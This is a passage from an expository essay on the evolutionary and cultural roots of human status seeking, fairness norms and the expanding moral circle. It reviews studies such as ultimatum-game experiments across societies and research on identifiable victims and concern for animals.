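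In the experiment, which involved 835 customers, 21.0% of those offered the platinum card accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the plain one. The look of the card mattered a good deal to them. When the bank called back people who had refused the plain card and offered a 25% discount, acceptance rose by only 3.7 percentage points.

Platinum customers were also more likely to use the card in restaurants and bars, where companions could see it. Nearly half of those who paid for a restaurant meal with it gave up discounts or cash back available on another card. Not everyone recognised the card's status, however. Only 59% of 500 people outside a range of Jakarta shopping centres correctly guessed which card required a higher income, compared with 82% of 113 people outside more expensive centres.

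In another experiment, the bank offered platinum customers a diamond card that cost more but had no extra benefits. When it told them that people with lower incomes could now get platinum, the share who accepted the diamond card rose from 22% to 41%, even though their platinum cards were otherwise unchanged. Only 93 customers took part, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Likes and followers

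Social media displays a running count of the attention people receive. In LearningWell's *The New Face of Popularity*, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein says online popularity looks much like status, except that people read it from numbers instead of inferring it from how others behave.

Users seem to treat like counts as status. *Why people post* proposes that users compare the likes they have now with the likes they expect from their next post, and are more likely to post again when they expect to do better. The researchers tested the model's assumptions and predictions in four further studies, including a social media game with real incentives. In *The Scroll of Approval* (2025), researchers reported that participants randomly given many likes on a simulated site felt more powerful online than those given few. A 2025 experiment by Bowen Xiao and colleagues, described in Simply Psychology's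 *Fewer Likes on Social Media Linked to Lower Self-Esteem in Young Adults*, linked fewer likes to lower self-esteem. Such experiments measure brief reactions and can't show the effects of counting likes for years.

The habit of watching whom others watch has also moved online. In *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers*, Niitsuma, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) apply Henrich and Gil-White's theory to influencers' reposts, attributing their spread to people's tendency to follow the prestigious. In a foraging camp, attention was a rough guide to skill because everyone could see what the admired hunter brought home. A follower count is a less reliable guide because it can grow just from being large already, and because people can buy followers.

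### How a drive with changing targets could drift

A sceptic could say that this drive is too flexible to test. If hunting, studying law and checking social media likes all count as status seeking, it seems no change in behaviour could show that the drive had drifted.

However, only some traits bring status. *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) compares theories that disagree about whether people gain status by being able to help others, harm them or both. In all of these theories, status depends on what a person can do for other people or to them. So we should expect a village to admire its best hunter or its best negotiator with the town, but not someone who stands out only for a trait that neither helps nor harms others.

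The claim that people have a drive for status can also be tested. If it is true, people should try harder when others are watching and care most about the abilities their own group values. Anderson and colleagues describe experiments that support both predictions. Participants gave more to a common fund when others could see their contributions. Stimulating people's desire for status in a business setting made them more overconfident about their critical thinking, but not about their athletic or artistic ability.

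Californian staff cared about their colleagues' salaries, and Indonesian customers preferred a more prestigious card to the plain one. The Soviet Union and China both abolished military ranks but later restored them. If the motive had drifted, people would have stopped caring what others thought of them. Groups would also go for generations without ranking their members, even with nobody enforcing equality.

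The motive could also drift if people came to want the marker instead of the esteem. A consultant who buys 10,000 fake followers to impress clients still wants esteem, but he would want something new if he preferred those followers to his colleagues' respect, even knowing that they were fake and that nobody else would see the number. The closest evidence comes from research described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), in which people felt just as good when others paid attention to their experiences as when others approved of them. This is weak evidence of drift, because attention from real people has probably always been part of prestige. A better test would be to give people likes from accounts they know are automated and see whether they still care.

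The general desire for the good opinion of the people around us has stayed robust, as a motive and in behaviour, even though people's specific ideals have changed. A boy who wants to be a lawyer has different ambitions from a grandfather who wanted to be a great hunter, and it is reasonable to call that a change in values.

### Contests for rank and comparison with strangers

Everyone in a department can become richer, but they can't all move up its pay ranking, because each person who rises pushes someone else down. Economists call goods *positional* when their value depends on having more of them than other people do. If every platinum customer upgrades to diamond, they all pay more and their ranking stays the same.

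Some status contests are useful because of what people do to win them. A forager who wants to be known as the best hunter brings meat back to camp. Anderson and colleagues describe designers at one firm who worked on their skills and helped coworkers partly to gain status. Using credit cards to compete for status, by contrast, mostly benefits the bank. Competition among South Korean parents over tutoring is in between, since children learn something from the lessons but the number of places at the top stays the same.

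Anderson and colleagues think competition for rank may explain why a country's average happiness often doesn't rise with its average income. Economists including Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers have found that absolute income matters more than this explanation suggests. Absolute and relative income could both matter, and a family that can now afford a dentist is better off even if all its neighbours can too.

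Modern media also let people compare themselves with far more rivals. In a foraging band with a few dozen adults, an ordinary singer may well be the best anyone has heard. Online, she can find thousands of better singers and compare her listener count with theirs.

It is less clear how much these strangers matter to her. In California and Norway, people mostly looked up the pay of colleagues or ordinary people they probably knew, even though they could find the pay of far more prominent people just as easily. People may therefore be hurt less by a film star's income than by a cousin's. The strangers most likely to cause distress are probably those who seem like peers, such as a girl her age in similar clothes whose photographs get forty times as many likes.

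## Fairness and the punishment of unfair behaviour

A low-paid university administrator who looks up her colleagues' salaries may be bothered by ranking below them, or she may think the university is treating her unfairly. Resentment of unfair treatment leads people to quit jobs, walk away from deals and sue neighbours over hedges, often at a loss to themselves.

### Why selection could favour a sense of fairness

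Inclusive fitness explains why people help relatives, but helping a non-relative has to bring some other return. In 1971 Trivers proposed that the return is later help, an arrangement known as *direct reciprocity*. The theory describes how animals should trade benefits over time, depending partly on how long their relationship will last (Krasnow and Delton, 2016, *Too Generous, Too Punitive?*).

Suppose that helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other person *b*, and that after each meeting there is a chance *w* that the two will meet again. Each stops helping if the other fails to help. Two people who always help each other gain *b* − *c* per meeting and can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. Someone who accepts help at the first meeting and gives none gains *b*, once. Helping is the better policy if

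(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*,

which simplifies to *wb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. If help is worth three times what it costs, it pays whenever that chance is above one in three.

Mutual help works only if people notice cheats and stop helping them, and resentment makes them do both. Cheating also damages a person's reputation. If a man hides meat from one neighbour, others who have only heard about it may later refuse to feed him too.

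Reciprocity explains why people trade favours but not why they care about the size of their share. The evolutionary theorists Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that partner choice explains this concern. If two equally good hunters bring home ten portions of meat and one insists on keeping seven, the other can look for someone who will split evenly. The greedy hunter ends up without a partner, and a hunter who always accepts three portions gets less food than he could elsewhere. As long as people are free to leave, selection should favour those who offer shares in line with what each person contributed and who reject offers well below that.

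### The ultimatum game

Economists measure this willingness to refuse with the *ultimatum game*. Two anonymous people have 10 units of money to divide, and they play only once. One of them, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share. The responder can accept it, or refuse and leave both with nothing. If the proposer offers 2 and the responder accepts, she gets 2 and the proposer keeps 8. If she refuses, she gives up 2 units to take 8 away from someone who treated her meanly.

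In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Students hardly ever play this way. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students most often offer half, offer between 40% and 45% on average, and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Americans have refused shares that small even when the total was $400.

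The refusals are better evidence of a concern for fairness than the offers. If responders refuse 2 of 10 units half the time, a proposer who offers 2 makes 4 on average (half of 8), while one who offers 5 almost always keeps 5. A selfish proposer should therefore split the money evenly. In the *dictator game*, where the second player cannot refuse, students' average gift falls to between 20% and 30% of the money, and the most common gift is nothing.

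### Fifteen small-scale societies

Students are a narrow sample of humanity, so Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders, forest gardeners and small farmers. The stakes were worth at least a day's wages. These are some of the results:

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
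| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia made the highest average offer, nearly 60%. Proposers didn't commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. But in about half of the societies, responders accepted nearly everything, as a selfish player would. In some of these, such as the Aché, hardly anyone received a low offer, so we know little about how they would have responded to one. The Machiguenga are a better test, because more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30%. They refused only one. When Henrich first ran the game there, responders tended to think they had been unlucky not to be the proposer, and didn't seem to feel wronged.

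People often played these games in ways that resembled their everyday dealings. When a Lamalera crew catches a whale, they cut it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, and most Lamalera proposers split the stake evenly. Au and Gnau responders refused offers above half about as readily as low ones. In their villages, a large gift creates an obligation that the giver can call in at an awkward time, so people often turn such gifts down. The Orma of Kenya played a different game, in which people pay into a common fund. They named it after the *harambee*, the collection they hold to build a school or a road, and contributed generously.

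The group that players came from predicted how they played, while their age, sex, schooling and wealth generally didn't. In one Ecuadorian settlement, the researchers paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The two peoples intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%.

Two features of a society together accounted for 47% of the differences in average offers. One was how much its economy depended on cooperation outside the family. The other combined how much people bought and sold with the size and political complexity of their communities. These measures were rough, because the anthropologists ranked the societies by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody thought they needed to move. Henrich and colleagues also couldn't tell whether trade makes people fairer or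 whether fairer people find it easier to trade.

### Markets, religion and community size

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reported a second round of experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. This time the researchers measured market integration by the share of calories that households bought, which ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and Missouri. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 25% to 51%.

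People in communities that bought more of their food made higher offers. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories bought went with an increase of 2 to 3.5 percentage points in the share offered, after adjusting for age, income, wealth and other differences. Market integration accounted for about half of the variation between populations in dictator-game gifts, which recipients cannot refuse. It is much less useful for predicting individual behaviour, since all the measures together explained only 8% to 14% of the variation between individuals. Papua New Guinea was again an exception, with high offers and very little trade.

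Christians and Muslims offered 6 to 10 points more in the ultimatum and dictator games than people who followed a local religion or none. But nearly nine in ten participants belonged to a world religion, and the rest came from only a few places. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent, and they treat the result as tentative.

The study also included a game with a bystander. One player divides 100 units with a second, who has no say, while the bystander has 50 units and can spend 10 of them, for no gain, to take 30 from the divider. If the divider gives away only 10 and the bystander punishes this, the divider finishes with 60, the second player with 10 and the bystander with 40. People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers, both as bystanders and as responders. The researchers' statistical model predicts that the most common response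 in a community of 50 people is to accept any offer, while in a community of 5,000 it is to punish any offer below half. Henrich and his team suggest that gossip discourages unfair behaviour in a small camp, but that in a town too few people know one another for it to work.

The association with trade is older than industry. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke analysed the folklore of 943 pre-industrial peoples and found that those with money and trade between communities told more stories about helping, trust and moral rules that apply to everyone. Their tales also featured more guilt, shame and anger. Enke presents tentative evidence that trade caused some of these differences.

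### Children who turn down sweets

People can object to unfairness by refusing to get less than someone else or by refusing to get more. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested for both responses in 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter offered sweets or other small treats to two children sitting opposite each other, and one child decided whether to accept the division. If that child rejected it, neither got anything. In some rounds, each child was offered one treat. In the others, the child who decided was offered one and the other child four, or the reverse.

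In all seven countries, children gave up their own treat to stop the other child from getting four. American and Canadian children did so by the age of four to six, and children in a Maya village in Mexico by about ten. Only children in Canada, the United States and Uganda also rejected four treats for themselves when the other child would get one, and they started doing so several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which may partly explain why children there rejected the larger share.

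Disliking a smaller share is therefore a much better candidate for an inherited reaction than disliking a larger one. But it may come from rivalry rather than a sense of fairness. A child who gives up one treat to destroy four of another child's might be defending her standing against a rival, a possibility Blake and colleagues take seriously. Both reactions could be beneficial in the long run, because refusing a smaller share shows others that they can't exploit you, and refusing a larger one makes you look like a good partner. The study included no foragers or herders, and children who were happy to take the larger share at ten may have come to dislike it by twenty.

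### Luck, merit and a six-dollar bonus

Adults disagree a good deal about which unequal shares are unfair. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries how to divide a bonus between two real workers who had done a small online job. One worker had earned a $6 bonus and the other had earned none. Participants could leave the bonus as it was, move $1.50 to the other worker, or give each worker $3. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided who got the bonus, and others that it had gone to the more productive worker. A third group also learned that a lottery had decided, but in their case redistribution wasted money, so an equal split left each worker with only $2.

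The researchers scored each decision from 0, for equal pay, to 1, for leaving one worker with everything. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average was 0.37 when luck had decided the bonus and 0.68 when productivity had. When redistribution was wasteful, the average for bonuses decided by luck rose only to 0.42. So most people cared far more about the source of the inequality than about the cost of redistribution.

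Countries differed most over whether luck justifies inequality. Norwegians usually split a lucky bonus equally, while people in China mostly let the winner keep it, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. In a follow-up study, Chinese adults accepted luck as a reason for inequality between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians accepted almost no inequality based on luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that the view that merit justifies higher pay but luck doesn't was most common in rich, democratic and individualistic countries. Richer people within a country also tend towards this view, according to *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022).

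These participants were dividing other people's money, so the experiment shows what they thought was right when they had nothing to gain. It can't show how a Chinese worker who lost the lottery would have felt about it. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that "luck" can mean different things in different countries, and that some peoples don't believe in it because they see a purpose behind every event.

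### Shared rules and local shares

Anthropologists' descriptions of moral rules show more agreement than the games do. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They searched accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's property. People approved of the behaviour in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

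Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven. They found most of the seven in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. This isn't fully independent support, because Curry worked on both studies. The method is also crude, since word counts can show that an ethnographer wrote about debts and favours, but not whether the people concerned thought it right to repay them.

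Some psychologists think cooperation is only part of morality. Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, for example, also includes purity, which covers things like disgust at forbidden foods. A search for only seven kinds of cooperation can't find moral rules of any other kind. People who agree on general principles can also disagree about how to apply them, since an official who gives his nephew a job helps his kin but cheats the other applicants. Curry's theory allows societies to rank the seven kinds of cooperation differently.

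Even so, the evidence suggests that people widely approve of returning favours, and that children in very different places object to getting less than another child. What counts as a fair share varies far more. Machiguenga responders seemed to find a quarter of the money acceptable, an offer that would have annoyed many American students. The Machiguenga might still resent a neighbour who ate at their house all year and never invited them back. But they had no established claim to a share of a visitor's money in an anonymous game, so a small offer broke no rule.

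### Generosity to strangers one will never meet again

Under *wb* > *c*, helping someone you will never see again can't benefit you, because *w* is zero. Yet people tip in restaurants far from home, and many give money away in the dictator game. In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, Fehr and Henrich (2003) use *strong reciprocity* to mean the tendency to repay gifts and punish unfairness even in anonymous, one-off encounters with non-relatives. Researchers disagree about why it exists.

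Terence Burnham and Dominic Johnson are among those who think fairness towards anonymous strangers is a mistake. They argue that our ancestors lived among people they knew, so selection never prepared the brain for true anonymity. A person in an economist's laboratory may know that nobody will find out what she gave, but she still feels as if they will. This would make fairness very robust as a motive and in behaviour, because it persists even when people know they are anonymous. In terms of fitness, it would be a growing mismatch, since city dwellers deal with strangers every day.

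Fehr and Henrich reject this view. They argue that the evidence points to strong reciprocity being an adaptation, so theories that can explain it only as a mistake are inadequate. One difficulty for the mistake theory is that people cooperate more when they know they will play again with the same partner, so they can at least partly tell repeated encounters from one-off ones.

Simulations in *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) suggest that generosity can evolve even in people who distinguish one-off encounters from repeated ones, because nobody can be certain which kind they are in. Suppose that helping loses the giver 1 point and gains the receiver 3, and that a lasting relationship involves ten exchanges. If you help a stranger who then disappears, you lose 1. If you refuse to help someone who would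 have become a regular partner, you receive 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, instead of gaining 2 at each of ten meetings, so you end up 17 worse off. With a partner who returns favours, helping is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is above one in eighteen, so even someone who is 90% sure that she will never see the stranger again should help.

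A chance meeting is some evidence that you will meet again, because on any given day you are more likely to run into someone who often crosses your path than someone who will do so only once. In *Meeting now suggests we will meet again*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2013) apply this point to the debate over how cooperation evolved.

McNally and Tanner objected that the simulations should allow for more flexible strategies, including forgiving ones. The objection has some force, because someone who starts out selfishly loses less if their partner forgives them. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) replied that selection should generally favour generosity wherever people can gain from trading favours and can't reliably tell when they are meeting for the last time. If they are right, kindness to strangers is robust in motive and behaviour, and on average it also benefited those who showed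 it in the ancestral environment. It could still be too generous for a motorway café, where almost every customer is a stranger passing through.

Henrich and his team propose a third explanation, that people learn to treat strangers fairly from norms that developed along with large societies. On this account, groups whose norms made trade with strangers safer prospered, others copied or joined them, and children came to hold those norms as their own values. The team's main evidence is that generosity to strangers depends strongly on how much food a community buys, and that the largest communities punish the most. They argue that neither pattern should appear if people were just mistakenly treating strangers like fellow villagers.

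A defender of Delton's view could answer that people are more generous where trade is common because they can expect to gain more from new partners. That might explain the offers, but it doesn't so easily explain why bystanders in large communities pay to punish someone who has done them no harm.

The accounts may also explain different parts of the same behaviour. Even the least generous population in the 2010 study gave 26% on average in the dictator game. An inherited readiness to treat strangers as possible partners could explain much of that minimum, though some players may have worried about what the experimenter would think. Local norms better explain why other populations gave nearly half.

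On this view, people inherit a robust dislike of being cheated and a robust capacity to learn their neighbours' rules. Fairness to strangers is less robust because it depends on which rules people learn. If a country's markets and courts collapsed, its people might stop dealing honestly with outsiders within a few generations but still be furious with a cousin who never repaid a loan.

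## Empathy and concern for distant people and animals

People benefit from being fair to strangers in a town full of customers and suppliers, but what they gain from sending money to earthquake survivors on another continent or campaigning against cages for hens is less obvious. The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that human kindness at first extends only to the family, then to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer developed the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Psychologists now use *moral circle* to mean the beings whose interests a person values for their own sake.

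### How distress produces concern

Empathy, in the narrow sense, means feeling something of what another being feels. Concern means wanting that being's situation to improve. The two often occur together, though a nurse can be very concerned about a patient in agony without sharing the agony.

*Creating a Compassionate World* reduces the underlying disposition to a rule: when there is a signal of distress or need, act to relieve it. The rule probably began with parental care, because birds and mammals that responded to the cries of their young lost fewer of them. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* suggests that primates later extended this response to other members of their group.

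Some animals respond to distress in others that aren't their young. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes rats that had learned to press a lever for food but stopped when pressing it gave a visible neighbour an electric shock. In another experiment, rats learned to free trapped cage-mates. When a second container held chocolate, they typically opened both and shared the chocolate. Wanting to end an unpleasant noise wouldn't explain why they shared, though it might explain why they freed their cage-mates.

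People usually feel more concern for relatives, members of their own group and people they can see. *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on In‐Group and Out‐Group* combined 30 brain-scanning studies with 880 participants and found several brain areas that responded more to members of the participant's own group during empathy tasks. But most of these studies were small, and a stronger brain response doesn't necessarily lead to more help.

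Empathy can also make people unfair. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reviews experiments on this by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues. In the best known, participants heard about a seriously ill girl on a charity's waiting list. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her ahead of children in greater need.

### One child or many

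Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people give more to one identifiable child than to a large number of anonymous victims. They paid 121 people at a student centre in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph and short description of a little girl, and the other had statistics about hunger in Africa. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

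Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. On average, they gave $1.36 for the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson therefore reduced giving to the girl and barely increased giving in response to the statistics.

Later research casts doubt on the size of this *identifiable-victim effect*. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, asked roughly 2,000 Americans how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give to save sick children. Names and photographs made no detectable difference to the amount, nor did the number of children (one or eight). Participants gave no more to a single child than to a group, even when they learned that the child was American like them. Majumder and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis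 of 41 results that found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. A later reanalysis that adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive findings put the correlation close to zero.

The photograph in the Pennsylvania experiment may therefore have mattered much less than the donations suggest. Even so, people gave no more money to help eight children in danger than to help one. *Morality in the anthropocene* likewise reports that people will give roughly the same amount to help 2,000 victims as 200,000.

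*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which a child's picture made people feel more but didn't make them willing to give more. People did offer more for a group of children if the researchers first asked how much they would give to help just one.

### How concern reaches new targets

The simplest way for concern to reach a new target is for that target to resemble an old one. A calf has large eyes and cries when separated from its mother, so, like a pet, it can trigger some of the same responses as a human baby. *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (Cohen Ben-Arye, 2024) found that meat-eaters gave more real money to save a runaway calf from slaughter when the appeal identified a single calf. Given the failed replications with human victims, this result needs repeating.

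Stories and images also affect which victims people think about. *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* (2026) found in experiments that reminders of needs around the world increased donations to an international cause, while reminders of local needs reduced them. In a field experiment with 105,000 donors, an appeal that mentioned fellow donors reduced giving by 33%, perhaps because it made people think of their own community and forget distant people they cared about.

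Contact with members of another group also tends to reduce hostility. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined more than 500 studies and found that people with more contact were generally less prejudiced. This is partly because tolerant people seek out more contact, but the link also appears in experiments where people couldn't choose whether to have contact.

Singer relies more on argument. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" doesn't justify it to anyone else. They need reasons that others can accept, such as the claim that everyone's suffering matters equally. Once they accept that claim, they have no good reason to exclude foreigners or pigs, who also suffer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it can carry people further than they meant to go.

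People can also become consistent by caring less, as the donors in Pennsylvania did when they learned about their bias. Asking people about helping one child first had the opposite effect, perhaps because after putting a value on helping one child, they find it awkward to offer the same amount for twenty. Consistency alone doesn't determine which way people will adjust. Singer's argument works best on someone who already cares about one victim and is unwilling to care less.

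In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell add that the safer people feel, the more they care about outsiders. In the ancestral environment, strangers could bring disease, raid a camp or compete for scarce food. Buchanan and Powell argue that humans therefore evolved to become more hostile to outsiders when they detect such threats, and can be more generous when they don't. Modern medicine, policing and plentiful food remove many signs of these threats. They also make generosity less of a sacrifice, since a family with plenty of food can give away the price of a meal without going hungry.

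Some experimental evidence supports this account. *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* reports that briefly frightening Chinese participants with pictures of unpleasant animals reduced their empathy for the pain of people of another race. It also reduced their empathy for outsiders who were only from another school. The animals had nothing to do with either group, so the participants hadn't learned anything new about the outsiders.

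Direct attempts to increase empathy have had mixed results. In an experiment in *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, 84% of people in the control condition hugged a member of their own group and 70% hugged an outsider. Among people encouraged to believe that empathy is unlimited, both rates were 86%. But *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* found that short online lessons of this kind could lower empathy but not raise it. It may be easier to persuade people that they have no empathy to spare than that they have plenty.

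### Measuring the moral circle

Psychologists can use the Moral Expansiveness Scale to compare people's moral circles. In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) ask people to place 30 people, animals, plants and other entities in one of four zones. Entities in the inner circle, whose welfare the person feels obliged to protect, score 3. Those in the outer circle score 2, those on the fringes 1 and those outside the boundary 0. The total ranges from 0 to 90.

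In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44. They placed family and friends closest, followed by members of their own group, admired people, stigmatised people and outsiders. The more sentient animals came next, then the natural environment, less sentient animals, plants and, last, villains. Higher scores predicted volunteering and a stated willingness to die to save others.

One weakness of the scale is that it combines breadth and depth of concern in one score. Someone who puts ten entities in the inner circle and excludes the other twenty scores 30, and so does someone who puts all thirty on the fringes. The first person might give up a great deal for those ten, while the second feels no obligation to anybody.

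Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues gave the moral expansiveness scale to 6,665 university students in dozens of countries (*Moral expansiveness around the world*, 2023). The average score was 46, and differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Students who were more trusting than others in their country had slightly wider moral circles. National income, prosperity, democracy and homicide rates had no detectable connection with the scores.

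This counts somewhat against the idea that security widens the moral circle, since richer and safer countries should then score higher. But university students in a poor or violent country are often among its more comfortable residents. The students were also 22 on average, so these results can't show how their grandparents would have answered.

Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, reported seven studies in which liberals directed relatively more concern towards the world as a whole and towards animals, while conservatives directed more towards family and nation. Some of the differences were tiny, such as the 0.065 correlation between conservatism and love of family. When participants could hand out as many "moral units" as they liked, liberals and conservatives gave about the same total but distributed it differently.

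One study asked people to click on the ring that best showed the extent of their moral circle, from immediate family out to everything in existence. Each ring included everything inside it, so a person who clicked on "all mammals" was including their children, not ranking them below other animals. The resulting heatmap became a popular meme. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) describes how commentators misread it as showing that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

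*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), by Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues, found that liberals and conservatives alike generally gave the most concern to those closest to them, in samples totalling about 5,000 Americans. When people could rate each group separately, those who cared more about distant beings didn't care less about close ones. When 899 people had to divide 100 points, liberals gave somewhat less to family and friends than conservatives did, but still put them first. Dolan reports that politics often explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant targets.

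People can thus keep the old bias towards those close to them and still care about others. Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) note that most people probably feel both that they should care more for those close to them and that they should extend concern as far as they can. These intuitions conflict only when time or money is short, which is often the case.

### Slavery, cruelty to animals and foreign aid

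Sacrifices that societies have made for distant people are better evidence of concern than questionnaire answers, which require no sacrifice. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to abolish slavery in most of its empire in 1833. Opponents of the trade had circulated a diagram of a slave ship packed with captives and a medallion of a kneeling African asking "Am I not a man and a brother?" Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, described his life in a best-selling book. Several hundred thousand people reportedly boycotted sugar from the West Indies.

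The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery largely because the Caribbean plantations had lost their economic value. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that they were still profitable when Parliament banned the trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for about sixty years. That was a lot to pay for people most British voters would never meet. But sympathy in Britain wasn't the only cause of abolition. Enslaved people freed themselves by revolution in Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery couldn't last. When it ended, the British government compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved.

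Legal protection for animals began in earnest in the same period. In 1822 Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle, horses and sheep cruelly, and in 1835 it banned bull-baiting and cockfighting. These laws mostly restricted the amusements and working lives of the poor, and fox-hunting remained legal in England until 2005. More recent laws cover animals with little obvious appeal. In 2022 Britain formally recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient, after a government-commissioned review of some 300 scientific studies, though the law didn't itself ban boiling lobsters alive. Lobsters don't whimper or have baby-like faces, so the case for protecting them had to rest mainly on evidence and argument.

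Foreign aid is more ambiguous evidence of concern for distant people. The rich countries on the main donors' committee gave about 0.33% of their combined national income in 2024, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7%. The economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found in 2000 that governments favoured former colonies and political allies as well as the poor. Some aid does go where it saves the most lives, as with the American programme that has paid for HIV treatment for millions of Africans since 2003. But governments can withdraw aid quickly, as when the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

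### Factory farms and genocide

People now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year for food, most of them raised in crowded industrial sheds. By number of animals, this is probably the largest failure of concern for animals in history, and it developed in countries that already had laws against cruelty. Farms moved indoors and shoppers came to see only packaged meat, so few people now encounter the cues that would trigger sympathy. Industrial farming could therefore spread without people ceasing to care about animals.

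Many people seem willing to pay a little more for eggs to improve farm animals' living conditions, but not to change what they eat. Californians voted in 2018 to require more space for hens, pigs and calves, and the European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012. But in 2022 nearly 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive animal farming.

Genocide requires people to act against sympathy even when the victims are in front of them. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. Many victims knew their killers, but this did not protect them. Extremist radio called the Tutsi cockroaches and warned listeners that Tutsi rebels were coming to enslave or kill them. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats and lice and blamed them for spreading typhus. Buchanan and Powell's theory explains why propagandists choose these themes.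 Talk of disease and invasion imitates the threats that once made outsiders dangerous, and can do so even in a country with modern hospitals.

In 1933, while it was persecuting Jews, Nazi Germany passed one of the strictest animal-protection laws of its time. Moral concern can therefore grow for some groups as it shrinks for others, and a single score for the size of the moral circle would not show the change.

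### Gods, ancestors and the dead

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that histories of moral progress count the beings people have begun to care about and ignore those they have stopped caring about. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state, gave treasure to temples and feared offending the gods. Families in many societies fed their dead, tended their tombs and kept land because their ancestors lay in it. Most people in the West now do none of this. Courts refuse to enforce some wishes of the dead, and Europeans once burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them into paint. Gwern also mentions prisoners, since the United States keeps tens of thousands of them in solitary confinement.

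The gods are the weakest of these examples. Someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo because he no longer believes in Apollo hasn't become less caring. Gwern quotes a similar point from C. S. Lewis, that people who stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in them hadn't become more humane. Gwern replies that even believers now let building projects destroy sacred places, so a change of belief can't explain everything. But many offerings to gods were made in exchange for rain or victory, and a person can trade with a powerful being without caring about its welfare.

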